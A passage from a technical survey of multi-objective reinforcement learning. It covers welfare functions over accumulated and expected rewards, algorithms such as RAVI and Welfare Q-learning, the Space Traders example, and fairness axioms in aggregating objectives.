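The taxi's best action depends on the rewards it has already collected and the time left. Suppose the score is the product and the taxi is in A with two slots left. If it has collected (1, 0), it should drive to B and give a ride there, for a total of (1, 1). If it has collected (0, 1), it should stay and give two rides, for a total of (2, 1). With (1, 0) but four slots left, it should first give another ride in A, because it can still finish with (2, 2).

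A nonlinear function can require a clock even in problems without a fixed end, because discounting shrinks later rewards relative to what the agent has already collected. (Objectives with different discount rates cause a similar difficulty even for weighted sums.) Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the function $W(\mathbf{v}) = v_1 + v_2^2$. Take an accumulated reward of (0, 0.25), a discount factor of 0.9, and a final choice between an action that pays (1, 1) and one that pays (2, 0). If the choice comes after $k$ steps, the scores are

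$$0.9^k + (0.25 + 0.9^k)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 2 \times 0.9^k + 0.25^2$$

The first action is better as long as $0.9^k$ is above 0.5, which holds up to $k = 6$. From the seventh step on, the second is better. Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent that ignores the time can lose almost its entire score. Their example does not show this, because an agent that always takes the first action gets at least half the best score at any time.

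Kim and colleagues express the same idea as a reward instead of a value function. They drop discounting, add the accumulated reward and the time to the state, and pay the agent for the change in its score:

$$\tilde{r}_t = W(\mathbf{c}_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - W(\mathbf{c}_t), \qquad \tilde{r}_0 = W(\mathbf{r}_0)$$

Over a run, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score remains:

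$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \tilde{r}_t = W\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{r}_t\Big)$$

Maximizing the expected sum of these scalar rewards is therefore the same as maximizing ESR, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do it on the larger state space. If $W$ is a weighted sum, the change in score is $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$ regardless of past rewards, so the agent doesn't need the memory. Some earlier methods gave the agent the whole score at the end of the run. The telescoping reward has the same total but gives the agent feedback during the run.

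With the product, the three-slot taxi's reward is 0 for the ride in A, 0 for the drive and 1 for the ride in B. Logarithmic Nash welfare needs an adjustment because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A common one is to use $\ln(v_i + \lambda)$ with a small $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, once the run is under way, the first delivery to a group gives a reward of 18.4 and the second gives 0.69.

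### Rounding the accumulated reward

The larger state space can be enormous. With discounting, two runs that collect the same rewards in a different order usually have different sums, so the number of possible sums can double at every step. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), keeps the number manageable by rounding each component of the accumulated reward down to a multiple of a chosen spacing $\alpha$. It works backwards from the end of the run:

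1. For every state and every rounded sum $\mathbf{c}$, set the value with no steps left to $W(\mathbf{c})$.
2. For one step left, try every action, add its discounted reward to $\mathbf{c}$, round the result, and look up the values of the possible next states.
3. Store the best action and its average value, then do the same for two steps left, and so on up to $H$.

The required spacing follows from how sensitive $W$ is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $d$ objectives, each rounding loses less than $\alpha$ per objective, so the losses over a run add up to less than $dH\alpha$. Suppose $W$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever its inputs change by less than $\delta$ in total. Then $\alpha = \delta/(dH)$ keeps the policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Peng and colleagues give the run time as

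$$O\big(|S|^2\,|A|\,(H/\alpha)^d\big) = O\big(|S|^2\,|A|\,(dH^2/\delta)^d\big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The loop over the steps left adds a further factor of at most $H$. Checking every possible history would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the run, roughly as $|S|^H$, whereas here the number of states enters only as a square.

The number of rounded sums still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 sums for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The guarantee can also require a very fine spacing. For an error of at most 1 in a discounted taxi problem, Peng and colleagues calculate that the spacing $\alpha$ must be 0.0025, which gives 40,000 levels per objective over 100 steps. In practice, they used spacings between 0.4 and 1.2 for this problem and still obtained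 good policies, although a finer spacing did not always give a better policy.

RAVI also requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, they propose a second algorithm, RAEE, which tries the least-tested actions until it has good estimates for part of the environment. It then runs RAVI on that part and explores further if the result is not good enough. They prove that RAEE takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. RAEE must be given the best achievable welfare in advance to determine when to stop. They did not test it in experiments.

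### Dividing indivisible goods

A better algorithm for Nash welfare is unlikely to avoid exponential computation. Fan and colleagues proved that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general. The difficulty comes from an older problem, that of dividing $m$ indivisible items among $n$ people who value them differently so as to maximize the Nash welfare of their total values. Euiwoong Lee showed in 2017 that this problem is APX-hard, which means that it is NP-hard to approximate the best division to within some fixed margin of error.

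Any such problem can be written as a small MOMDP with one state for each item and one action for each person. In the state for item $j$, action $i$ gives the item to person $i$. The reward is that person's value for the item, $v_{ij}$, on objective $i$ and 0 on all others, and the agent moves on to the next item. After $m$ steps without discounting, the return vector lists what each person's share is worth to them, so its Nash welfare equals that of the division. An efficient algorithm for near-optimal policies would therefore also find near-optimal divisions. This holds even if the policies are randomized, because a policy's average welfare cannot exceed that of its best run, and a few repeated runs will usually include one about as good as the average.

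The agent needs no memory in this problem. It visits each state once, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, but finding that policy is hard. The difficulty does not carry over to SER with randomized policies, because tossing a coin to decide about an item has the same effect on expected returns as splitting the item in two. The agent can then find the best policy by convex optimization over occupancy measures.

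Finding the exact optimum is already hard with two people who agree on what each item is worth. If the items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the best division gives one person the 8 and 7 and the other person the rest, for a product of $15 \times 15 = 225$. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into equal halves is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. It is easy when the numbers are small because a table of running totals is short, and RAVI's rounding keeps its table short in the same way. Each additional person adds a dimension to the table. The hardness proof relies on this growth in the number of people, so it does not contradict RAVI's guarantee for a fixed number of objectives.

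### The grid taxi

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a larger taxi problem. The taxi moves on a grid of 15 by 15 cells for 100 steps and carries one passenger at a time. There are two to five queues of passengers, each with its own pick-up and drop-off point. Each queue is an objective, a delivery earns 1 for its queue, and there is no discounting. They ran every method from ten random initializations and compared RAVI with four others:

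- a weighted sum with equal weights
- two mixtures that divide the 100 steps equally among the queues and follow the best policy for one queue at a time, one learned by Q-learning and the other computed from the known transitions
- Welfare Q-learning, Fan and colleagues' version of Q-learning for welfare functions

The average Nash welfare was:

| Queues | RAVI | Weighted sum | Better mixture | Welfare Q-learning |
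|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 0 | 6.41 | 5.34 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |

The weighted sum scored zero because it left at least one queue without a delivery in every run. With two queues, its score on another welfare function corresponds to about 17 deliveries, all to the same queue. RAVI's policy must have made at least 15 to reach a Nash welfare of 7.56, so serving both queues reduced the total by at most two. Peng and colleagues tried only equal weights, but in a similar taxi problem Fan and colleagues searched over many combinations of weights, and the best weighted sum still had the lowest Nash welfare of all methods. The mixtures failed with five queues because their blocks of 20 steps did not suit every queue.

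Transitions in this environment are deterministic, so a fixed itinerary can do as well as a policy that depends on its accumulated reward. The experiment therefore measures how well each method finds a balanced plan, not how well an agent uses memory to respond to chance, as the example with $n$ users requires.

Peng and colleagues also tried the minimum and three generalized means, with $p$ at −10, 0.001 and 0.9. RAVI had the highest average in 17 of the 20 combinations of welfare function and number of queues. It lost in these three:

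| Welfare function | Queues | RAVI | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 (mixture) |
| Minimum | 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 (mixture) |
| Generalized mean, $p = 0.001$ | 3 | 3.31 | 3.46 (mixture) |

These losses are odd, because RAVI should be exact here. The accumulated rewards are whole numbers and the spacing was 1, so rounding changes nothing. In all three rows, a policy that RAVI found in another run would have beaten every other method. With two queues and $p = -10$, RAVI scored 5.279, which is the generalized mean of 5 and 6 deliveries. That policy has a minimum of 5, while the run that was supposed to maximize the minimum reached only 3. With three queues, the score of 3.115 for $p = -10$ corresponds to 3, 3 and 4 deliveries, a minimum of 3. Generalized means never fall as $p$ rises, so the policy with a Nash welfare of 5.00 would also have scored at least 5.00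 at $p = 0.001$.

The reported run times suggest an explanation for the three losses. RAVI does the same work for every welfare function if its table is the same size, yet with five queues it took 0.04 hours for $p = -10$, 1.46 hours for Nash welfare and 118.63 hours for $p = 0.9$. The tables probably stopped at different totals to save memory. If a table ends at three deliveries per queue, a fourth adds nothing to the score the algorithm calculates. The losses would then be due to the settings of those runs rather than to the method.

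Coarse rounding can make RAVI fail. In the taxi problem, RAVI scored 0 on every welfare function at a spacing of 2 or more, because the reward from a single delivery rounds to zero and the accumulated reward never grows.

In a second test, an agent had 20 steps to collect resources $R$ on a grid where enemies occupied a third of the cells. Its score was $R - \max(0, (D-2)^3)$, where $D$ is the damage taken, so the first two units of damage carried no penalty and each later unit was penalized more than the one before. RAVI averaged 3.40, compared with 1.44 for Welfare Q-learning and 1.20 for the weighted sum.

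### Welfare Q-learning and its convergence proof

Welfare Q-learning avoids the large table. For each state and action it stores a single vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$, an estimate of the future reward on each objective. When it acts, it takes the past into account by choosing the action with the highest

$$W\big(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^k\, \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of steps taken so far. When it learns, it leaves the past out. After a reward $\mathbf{r}$ and a move to state $s'$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest $W(\gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s',a^*))$ and moves $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ a little way towards $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s',a^*)$.

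This is enough for the example with $n$ users. In the last state, the agent adds each possible reward vector to what it has collected and leaves out the right person. In longer problems, the mismatch between acting and learning can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the agent has collected (0, 10) and must choose between two doors, with no discounting. Behind the first door it can take either (1, 1) or (10, 0), and behind the second it gets (2, 2). The learning rule ignores the past, so it records the first door as worth (1, 1). The agent then compares products of 11 and 24 and takes the second door, although taking (10, 0) behind the first would have given a product of 100. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

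They do claim that its estimates converge. Their proof treats learning as the repeated application of an operator $\mathcal{T}$ that updates all entries of the table at once:

$$(\mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q})(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*)\big]$$

According to the proof, $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most $\eta$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma\eta$ after the update. Banach's fixed-point theorem would then guarantee that repeated updates converge to the same limit from any starting table.

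A near tie shows that the contraction step is wrong. Suppose only one state can follow, it has two actions, and $W$ is the product. The actions' vectors are (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) in one table, and (4, 1) and (1, 4.01) in another, so no entry differs by more than 0.01. But $\mathcal{T}$ picks (4.01, 1) from the first table and (1, 4.01) from the second, which differ by 3.01 on each objective. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the updated tables differ by 2.709, while the bound in the proof is 0.009.

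This cannot happen with a single reward. If two lists of numbers differ by at most 0.01 in each place, their maxima also differ by at most 0.01, even if they occur in different places. With vectors, this holds only for the highest score, and the vector that achieves it can change abruptly. The proof fails to account for this because it assumes that the chosen action has the largest value on a single objective, whereas the algorithm chooses by the welfare of the whole vector.

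Fan and colleagues took their fixed-point theorem from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), which proves a contraction for linear preferences. With equal weights, (4, 1) and (1, 4) are also close to a tie, and the chosen vector jumps just as far. But the weighted sum of $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\mathbf{Q}$ depends on $\mathbf{Q}$ only through the weighted sum of $\mathbf{Q}$, so the scores contract even though the vectors do not. Under the product, the updated score depends on the whole vector, so measuring distance by scores does not make the proof work.

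A failed proof can still have a true conclusion, but here the claimed limit need not exist. Take the assistant that buys one dessert a week for Ann or Ben, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single state and a discount factor of 0.9. If $\mathcal{T}$ currently uses $(x, y)$ as the value of the future, the two options are worth

$$(1 + 0.9x,\ 0.9y) \quad \text{and} \quad (0.9x,\ 1 + 0.9y)$$

The product is higher for Ann's dessert exactly when $y$ is greater than $x$. So if Ben's future value is higher, the update picks Ann's dessert, which makes Ann's value higher, and the next update picks Ben's. The values eventually alternate between about (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26). No table stays the same under $\mathcal{T}$. One that always picked Ann's dessert would have to settle at (10, 0), where the product is higher for Ben's.

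The actual algorithm changes its estimates gradually, so with shrinking steps it may still settle near the average of the two vectors, (5, 5). This would be a different kind of limit from the one in the proof, and Fan and colleagues' interpretation of the limit as the return of a specific stationary policy would not apply.

Peng and colleagues, who all three co-authored the earlier paper, mention no correction. In 2025 they still listed Welfare Q-learning among algorithms with "desirable convergence properties".

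## A delivery route with uncertain outcomes: why state-by-state choice fails

Under ESR, the best action can depend on what the agent has collected earlier in the same run. Under SER, it can also depend on what happens in other runs, because the scalarization function applies to an average over all of them. In 2020, Vamplew and colleagues showed that this can make Q-learning settle on a dominated policy. Their example, Space Traders, is a delivery problem with only two decisions.

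A spaceship takes goods from its home planet, A, to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a direct route, where pirates may stop it; a longer indirect route without pirates; or a teleporter, which takes no time but is the most likely of the three to fail. Any failure ends the run. The first objective is a reward of 1 for getting home, and the second is the negative of the time taken.

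| Leg | Route | Probability of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | (0, −12) | – |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | (1, −10) | – |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

There are nine deterministic policies, named here by their outward and return routes. DI, for example, goes out directly and returns indirectly. It reaches B in 90% of runs, so its average time is $0.9 \times (6+10) + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5$. The average returns are:

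| Outward route | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleport return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | II (1, −22) | ID (0.9, −19.9) | IT (0.85, −12) |
| Direct | DI (0.9, −14.5) | DD (0.81, −12.61) | DT (0.765, −5.5) |
| Teleport | TI (0.85, −8.5) | TD (0.765, −6.715) | TT (0.7225, 0) |

The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. Only II, ID and DI meet the threshold, and DI is the fastest of them. No weighted sum selects DI, because it lies below the line between TI and II. ESR doesn't suit this requirement either, because a single run has a success reward of 0 or 1, so only II, which always succeeds, would meet a threshold of 0.88 on every run.

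### How Q-learning arrives at ID

Q-learning estimates the return leg first. At B the agent has no success reward yet, whichever route it took there, so it compares (1, −10) for the indirect route, (0.9, −7.9) for the direct route and (0.85, 0) for the teleporter. The teleporter falls below the success threshold, so the agent chooses the direct route, which is faster than the indirect one. At A, its options are then ID, DD and TD, and only ID meets the threshold. ID succeeds exactly as often as DI but takes 5.4 units longer on average.

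The mistake happens at B. Whether a 90% chance of getting home is good enough depends on how often the ship reaches B. The ship always reaches B by the indirect route, so the return leg needs a success rate of only 0.88. By the direct route it reaches B 90% of the time, so the return leg needs a success rate of $0.88/0.9 \approx 0.978$, which only the indirect return route achieves. But an agent reaches B only in runs where the outward leg succeeded, and neither its state nor its accumulated reward records the runs where that leg failed.

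In general, suppose a policy reaches state $s$ with probability $p$, and at most once per run. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the average reward it has collected by then, $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ the average reward that follows action $a$, and $\mathbf{m}$ the average return of the runs that never reach $s$. Without discounting, the SER score of choosing $a$ is

$$u\big(p\,(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{Q}(s,a)) + (1-p)\,\mathbf{m}\big)$$

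Under ESR, the runs that never reach state $s$ add the same amount to the score of every action at $s$, so the agent can ignore them when choosing an action there. The same holds for a weighted sum. SER with a nonlinear function averages the returns from those runs with the rest before applying the function, so they can change how the actions rank.

Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described this difficulty in 2007 for planning with known probabilities. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) brought it to the attention of reinforcement learning researchers in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*. In the planning example, the agent ends up on one branch with probability 0.8 and on another with probability 0.2, and the whole plan must succeed at least 60% of the time. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time on the common branch, it has already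 met the requirement and can take the lowest-cost option on the rare branch, even one that always fails. An agent that required 60% success on each branch would incur extra cost for safety it doesn't need.

### Attempts to repair Q-learning

Vamplew and colleagues first adapted Q-learning to SER by adding up the expected reward of each past action instead of the reward the agent actually received. This helps when only the rewards are random. In their test problem, the first step gives a reward of (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability, and the total on the first objective must average at least 4.4. An agent that tracks its actual reward chooses its next action based on which reward it received, and averages (4.6, 5). An agent that tracks the expected reward of 2 always chooses an action giving (2.5, 6), and averages (4.5, 6). Both agents meet the threshold, but the second does better because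 it gets more on the second objective.

The change makes no difference in Space Traders, because the expected success reward on arriving at B is also zero. Of 20 training runs of 20,000 deliveries each, 12 ended with ID, four with II, two with IT and one with DI (the published counts add up to 19).

Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, tested several remedies. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, developed this work further. They ran each method 20 times with a constant learning rate, the weight that each new experience receives in the estimates, and 20 times with a rate that fell to zero. The table shows how many runs ended with DI:

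| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with expected accumulated reward | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics from all runs (MOSS) | 15 | 20 |
| Choice among whole policies | 14 | 20 |

With the falling rate, the original method ended with ID every time. Its one success with the constant rate was therefore due to noise.

The redesigned rewards give −1 on the success objective for any failure, which moves the equivalent threshold to 0.76. After a direct outward leg, the expected accumulated reward at B is now −0.1. A direct return adds 0.8, and the total of 0.7 is below the threshold, so the agent returns indirectly. Ding and colleagues then added a state that delayed the penalty for a failed direct trip, which returned the expected accumulated reward at B to zero. None of the 20 runs found DI.

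The redesign is fragile even without the extra state. If the user required a success rate of 0.82, the new threshold would be 0.64, and the agent would accept a direct return after a direct outward leg because 0.7 exceeds 0.64. But the true total for DD is 0.62, so the agent would reject DD at A. It would end up with IT, although TI succeeds equally often and is faster.

MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning) estimates $p$ and $\mathbf{m}$ from experience and scores actions with the formula above. It found DI in the original problem but failed to find ID in a variant where different travel times make ID the best policy. Its statistics include exploratory trips, some of which fail on the way to B. A direct return meets the threshold only if the ship reaches B in at least 97.8% of runs, and exploration kept the estimated rate below that. Ding also tried collecting the statistics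 in a separate phase under the agent's current best policy, but this did not solve the problem.

Even knowing every average exactly might not be enough. Suppose the agent follows ID in the original problem. Changing only the return route gives II, which is slower, or IT, which misses the threshold. Changing only the outward route gives DD or TD, both of which miss the threshold. Moving from ID to DI requires changing both choices at once, which an agent that improves one state at a time never does.

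Choosing among whole policies avoids the difficulty because the agent commits to one of the nine policies at the start and learns only each policy's average return. But the number of deterministic policies is $|A|^{|S|}$, so a problem with three actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion.

With the constant learning rate, this method still failed in six of 20 runs. DI's true success rate of 0.9 is only 0.02 from the threshold, and a running average that gives each new delivery a weight of 0.01 varies around that rate with a standard deviation of about 0.021. In one run, the estimate for DD, whose true success rate is 0.81, twice rose above the threshold after a lucky streak.

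In the journal version of the study, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) mention another method, K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024. It finds the best policy in most runs by basing its estimates on the entire history of the run, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. They also suggest that the problem attracted little notice because the standard test problems, such as Deep Sea Treasure, were mostly deterministic.

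### A convex program over occupancy measures

All these remedies look for a deterministic policy. Vamplew and colleagues point out that if the agent may choose its route at random, following TI with probability 0.65 and II otherwise gives an average of about (0.90, −13.2), which dominates DI. Weighted sums can find both TI and II. A mixture of 80% TI and 20% II meets a threshold of exactly 0.88 and takes 11.2 units on average, compared with 14.5 for DI. Since TI and II both return indirectly, the agent only has to randomize the outward route.

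When the transition probabilities are known, one can compute such policies directly. The unknowns are the occupancy measures, the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; u\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)\Big) \quad \text{subject to the balance equations}$$

The constraints and the expression inside $u$ are linear, so if $u$ is concave, this is a convex program and every local optimum is global. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) uses this approach for the minimum, generalized Gini welfare and Nash welfare of expected returns, with separate frequencies for each step of a fixed-length run. For the minimum, the problem becomes a linear program that maximizes a number $z$, subject to every objective's expected return being at least $z$.

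Space Traders also becomes a linear program. Let $a_I$, $a_D$ and $a_T$ be the probabilities of the three outward routes, and let $b_I$, $b_D$ and $b_T$ be the probabilities that the ship reaches B and then takes each return route. The task is to minimize the average time

$$12a_I + 5.5a_D + 10b_I + 7.9b_D$$

subject to

$$a_I + a_D + a_T = 1, \qquad b_I + b_D + b_T = a_I + 0.9a_D + 0.85a_T$$

$$b_I + 0.9b_D + 0.85b_T \ge 0.88$$

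with no probability below zero. The solution is $a_T = 0.8$, $a_I = 0.2$ and $b_I = 0.88$. The second equation supplies what the Q-learning agent lacked at B, because it ties the return leg to how often the ship gets there.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them as it goes. Mandal and Gan bound the regret, the total welfare lost over $T$ runs compared with always following the best policy. For $n$ users and runs of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about $H^2|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$ for the minimum and the Gini function, and about $nH^{n+1}|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$ for the Nash product. They also prove that regret for the product must grow exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product, which can reach $H^n$. Divided by that maximum, the upper bound grows only in proportion to $n$.

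### Slopes as temporary weights

The convex program needs a variable for every state and action, which is impractical in large problems. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a stochastic policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises its score. For SER, the chain rule gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_i}(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\; \nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi}$$

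This is the gradient for a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of $u$ at the current average return. The agent estimates its average return, computes the weights, takes a small step towards a better policy for that weighted sum, and repeats. While the weights are fixed, each step is an ordinary single-reward problem, and the Bellman equation holds again. The weights contain the necessary information about other runs, in one number per objective.

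If the three-slot taxi with logarithmic Nash welfare serves A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, it averages 2.4 rides in A and 0.4 in B. The slopes of the welfare function are then $1/2.4 \approx 0.42$ for A and $1/0.4 = 2.5$ for B, so a ride in B counts six times as much as a ride in A. Two rides in B score 5 and three rides in A score 1.25, so the taxi should serve B more often. With a fair coin, it averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B, the two plans tie at 2, and the adjustment stops. The steps have to be small because a taxi that switched completely to the better plan each time would jump between the neighbourhoods.

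Slope weights also imply a guarantee for each user. At the Nash optimum $\mathbf{V}^*$, no achievable $\mathbf{V}$ has a higher sum under the weights $1/V_i^*$, so $\sum_i V_i/V_i^* \le n$. With non-negative returns, no term can exceed $n$, so each user gets at least $1/n$ of the most that any policy could give them. Mandal and Gan use these optimality conditions to prove a narrower version comparing the Nash optimum with the policy that maximizes the minimum return. The fair coin meets the broader bound exactly, giving A 1.5 of a possible 3 rides and B 1 of a possible 2.

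### Bias in the slopes

In practice, the agent must estimate its average return from a limited number of runs. Even if that estimate is right on average, the slope computed from it usually isn't. Suppose an objective's return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average return is 1, where the logarithm has a slope of 1. An agent that uses a single run computes a slope of 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. With two runs, the average slope is 1.17. Repeating the update does not remove this error, because the computed slope is too high on average each time.

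Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this bias increases the number of samples needed. If they assume only that the slopes change at a limited rate, the bound on the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of runs in a batch. Keeping the bound below $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ runs for every update. Earlier policy gradient methods therefore needed about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples in total to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a single reward. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes 100 million samples at the first rate and 10,000 at the second.

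Their remedy is multi-level Monte Carlo, which usually uses a small batch but occasionally a large one to correct the bias. Let $\mathbf{w}_B$ be the slopes computed from $B$ runs. For each update, the algorithm draws a whole number $q \ge 1$ with probability $2^{-q}$, collects $2^q$ runs and uses the weights

$$\mathbf{w}_1 + 2^q\,\big(\mathbf{w}_{2^q} - \mathbf{w}_{2^{q-1}}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{2^{q-1}}$ comes from the first half of the same runs. If $2^q$ exceeds a set maximum, it collects one run and uses $\mathbf{w}_1$. On average, the factor $2^q$ cancels the probability $2^{-q}$, and the differences telescope. The expected weights therefore equal those from a batch of the maximum size. With a maximum of 1,024, the algorithm collects about 10 runs per update on average. Individual estimates are noisier than those from a full batch, but the noise averages out over many updates,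 while the bias would not.

Combined with the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, this method needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the correction is unnecessary if the rate at which the function's slopes change also varies smoothly. Estimates that are too high and too low then mostly cancel, so the bias shrinks as $1/B$ and ordinary batches achieve the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate. Logarithmic Nash welfare meets this condition as long as every objective's average return stays above some positive number. The minimum and the threshold rule meet neither smoothness condition, because the slope of the minimum jumps when a different objective becomes the lowest, and the threshold rule is discontinuous.

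The guarantees also assume that the policy's parameters always have enough influence on its actions, which avoids part of the exploration problem. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, address exploration by adding a bonus for poorly known parts of the environment. They study concave functions of the occupancy measure in problems where a limited number of known features describe the transitions. The function's slopes again serve as a temporary reward, this time for each state and action. Their algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples if it collects new runs for every update and about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if it reuses old ones, apart from an error that depends on the policy class. But their function must be a sum of separate terms for each step, so the result doesn't directly cover the Nash welfare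 of whole returns.

### The price of avoiding chance

For concave functions, SER is therefore much easier to optimize than ESR. Each extra objective adds one linear expression to SER's convex program, whereas in ESR it adds a dimension to the table of accumulated rewards.

This advantage depends on randomized policies. If a deterministic policy has to divide indivisible items, every run is the same, so SER is as hard as ESR. Ding and colleagues recommend policy gradients for future work. They cite a 2024 finding by Röpke and colleagues that such methods typically drift towards deterministic policies, and that users can enforce determinism after training. In Space Traders, enforcing determinism by always taking the more likely outward route would turn the best mixture into TI, which succeeds 85% of the time and misses the threshold.

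## Two claimants and one prize: what a composite agent can coherently want

The best policy under SER is often a gamble, like the taxi's coin or the mixed route in Space Traders, and every run of it may score worse than an option the agent rejected. This raises the question of what a composite agent, which builds its preferences from those of several objectives, can coherently want.

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a claim to a prize that cannot be split and is worth 1 to whoever gets it. An agent that acts for both can give it to Ann, for a return of (1, 0), or to Ben, for (0, 1). It can also toss a fair coin, or sell the prize and share the proceeds, which leaves each with 0.45 after fees. The numbers are the same as in the earlier choice between two treatments, but each component is now a different person's return.

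| Option | Average return | Nash welfare of the average (SER) | Average Nash welfare (ESR) | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize to Ann | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prize to Ben | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sale | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An agent that uses SER tosses the coin, and one that uses ESR sells the prize. Each choice breaks a principle that many people accept.

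### A preference reversal and an overruled vote

Under the independence axiom, if prospect $p$ is better than prospect $q$, then a gamble between $p$ and a third prospect $r$ must be better than the same gamble with $q$ in place of $p$. The chance of $r$ is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes the axiom as the irrelevance of unrealized alternatives.

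Under SER with Nash welfare, the sale is better than giving the prize to Ben, by 0.45 to 0. Now combine each of these with an even chance that Ann gets the prize:

- Ann gets the prize, or the agent sells it: the average is (0.725, 0.225), which scores 0.40.
- Ann gets the prize, or Ben does: the average is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5.

The order has reversed, so SER violates independence.

The violation causes trouble once the coin has landed. If Ann wins, the return is (1, 0), which has a Nash welfare of 0. An agent that then compares its options afresh scores another toss at 0.5, so it tosses again, and it will do the same after every result. Even if each extra toss reduced the prize's remaining value by 5%, tossing would still score higher than selling, so the agent would continue, and after 14 extra tosses less than half the value would be left. Ann and Ben would both have been better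 off in expectation if the agent had stopped after the first toss.

An agent that maximizes ESR has no reason to toss again, because the coin scores 0 both before and after it lands. But Ann and Ben each have an expected return of 0.5 under the coin and 0.45 under the sale. Choosing the sale therefore violates the Pareto principle for prospects, or ex-ante Pareto, which says that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. If Ann and Ben care only about their expected returns, the agent chooses the sale even though both of them prefer the coin.

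Fan and colleagues, who use nearly the same example, choose ESR because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average. That is a reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles while keeping it for outcomes that are certain.

How serious the violation is depends on what the components represent. A patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable does not wrong anyone by refusing a gamble that offers only one of the two. But when the components are people with claims of their own, overruling all of them needs more justification.

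### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum avoids both faults. With any weight $w$ on Ann and $1-w$ on Ben, the coin scores 0.5 and the sale 0.45, so the agent chooses the coin, as both Ann and Ben prefer. The score of a gamble is also the average of the scores of its results, so adding the same part to two gambles never reverses the agent's preference between them. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under plausible assumptions, no other kind of rule avoids both faults.

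Kenneth Arrow's famous impossibility theorem of 1951, about combining individual rankings into one, dealt with options whose results everyone knows. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount, Harsanyi instead built a theory of social welfare on the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is about gambles. That theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
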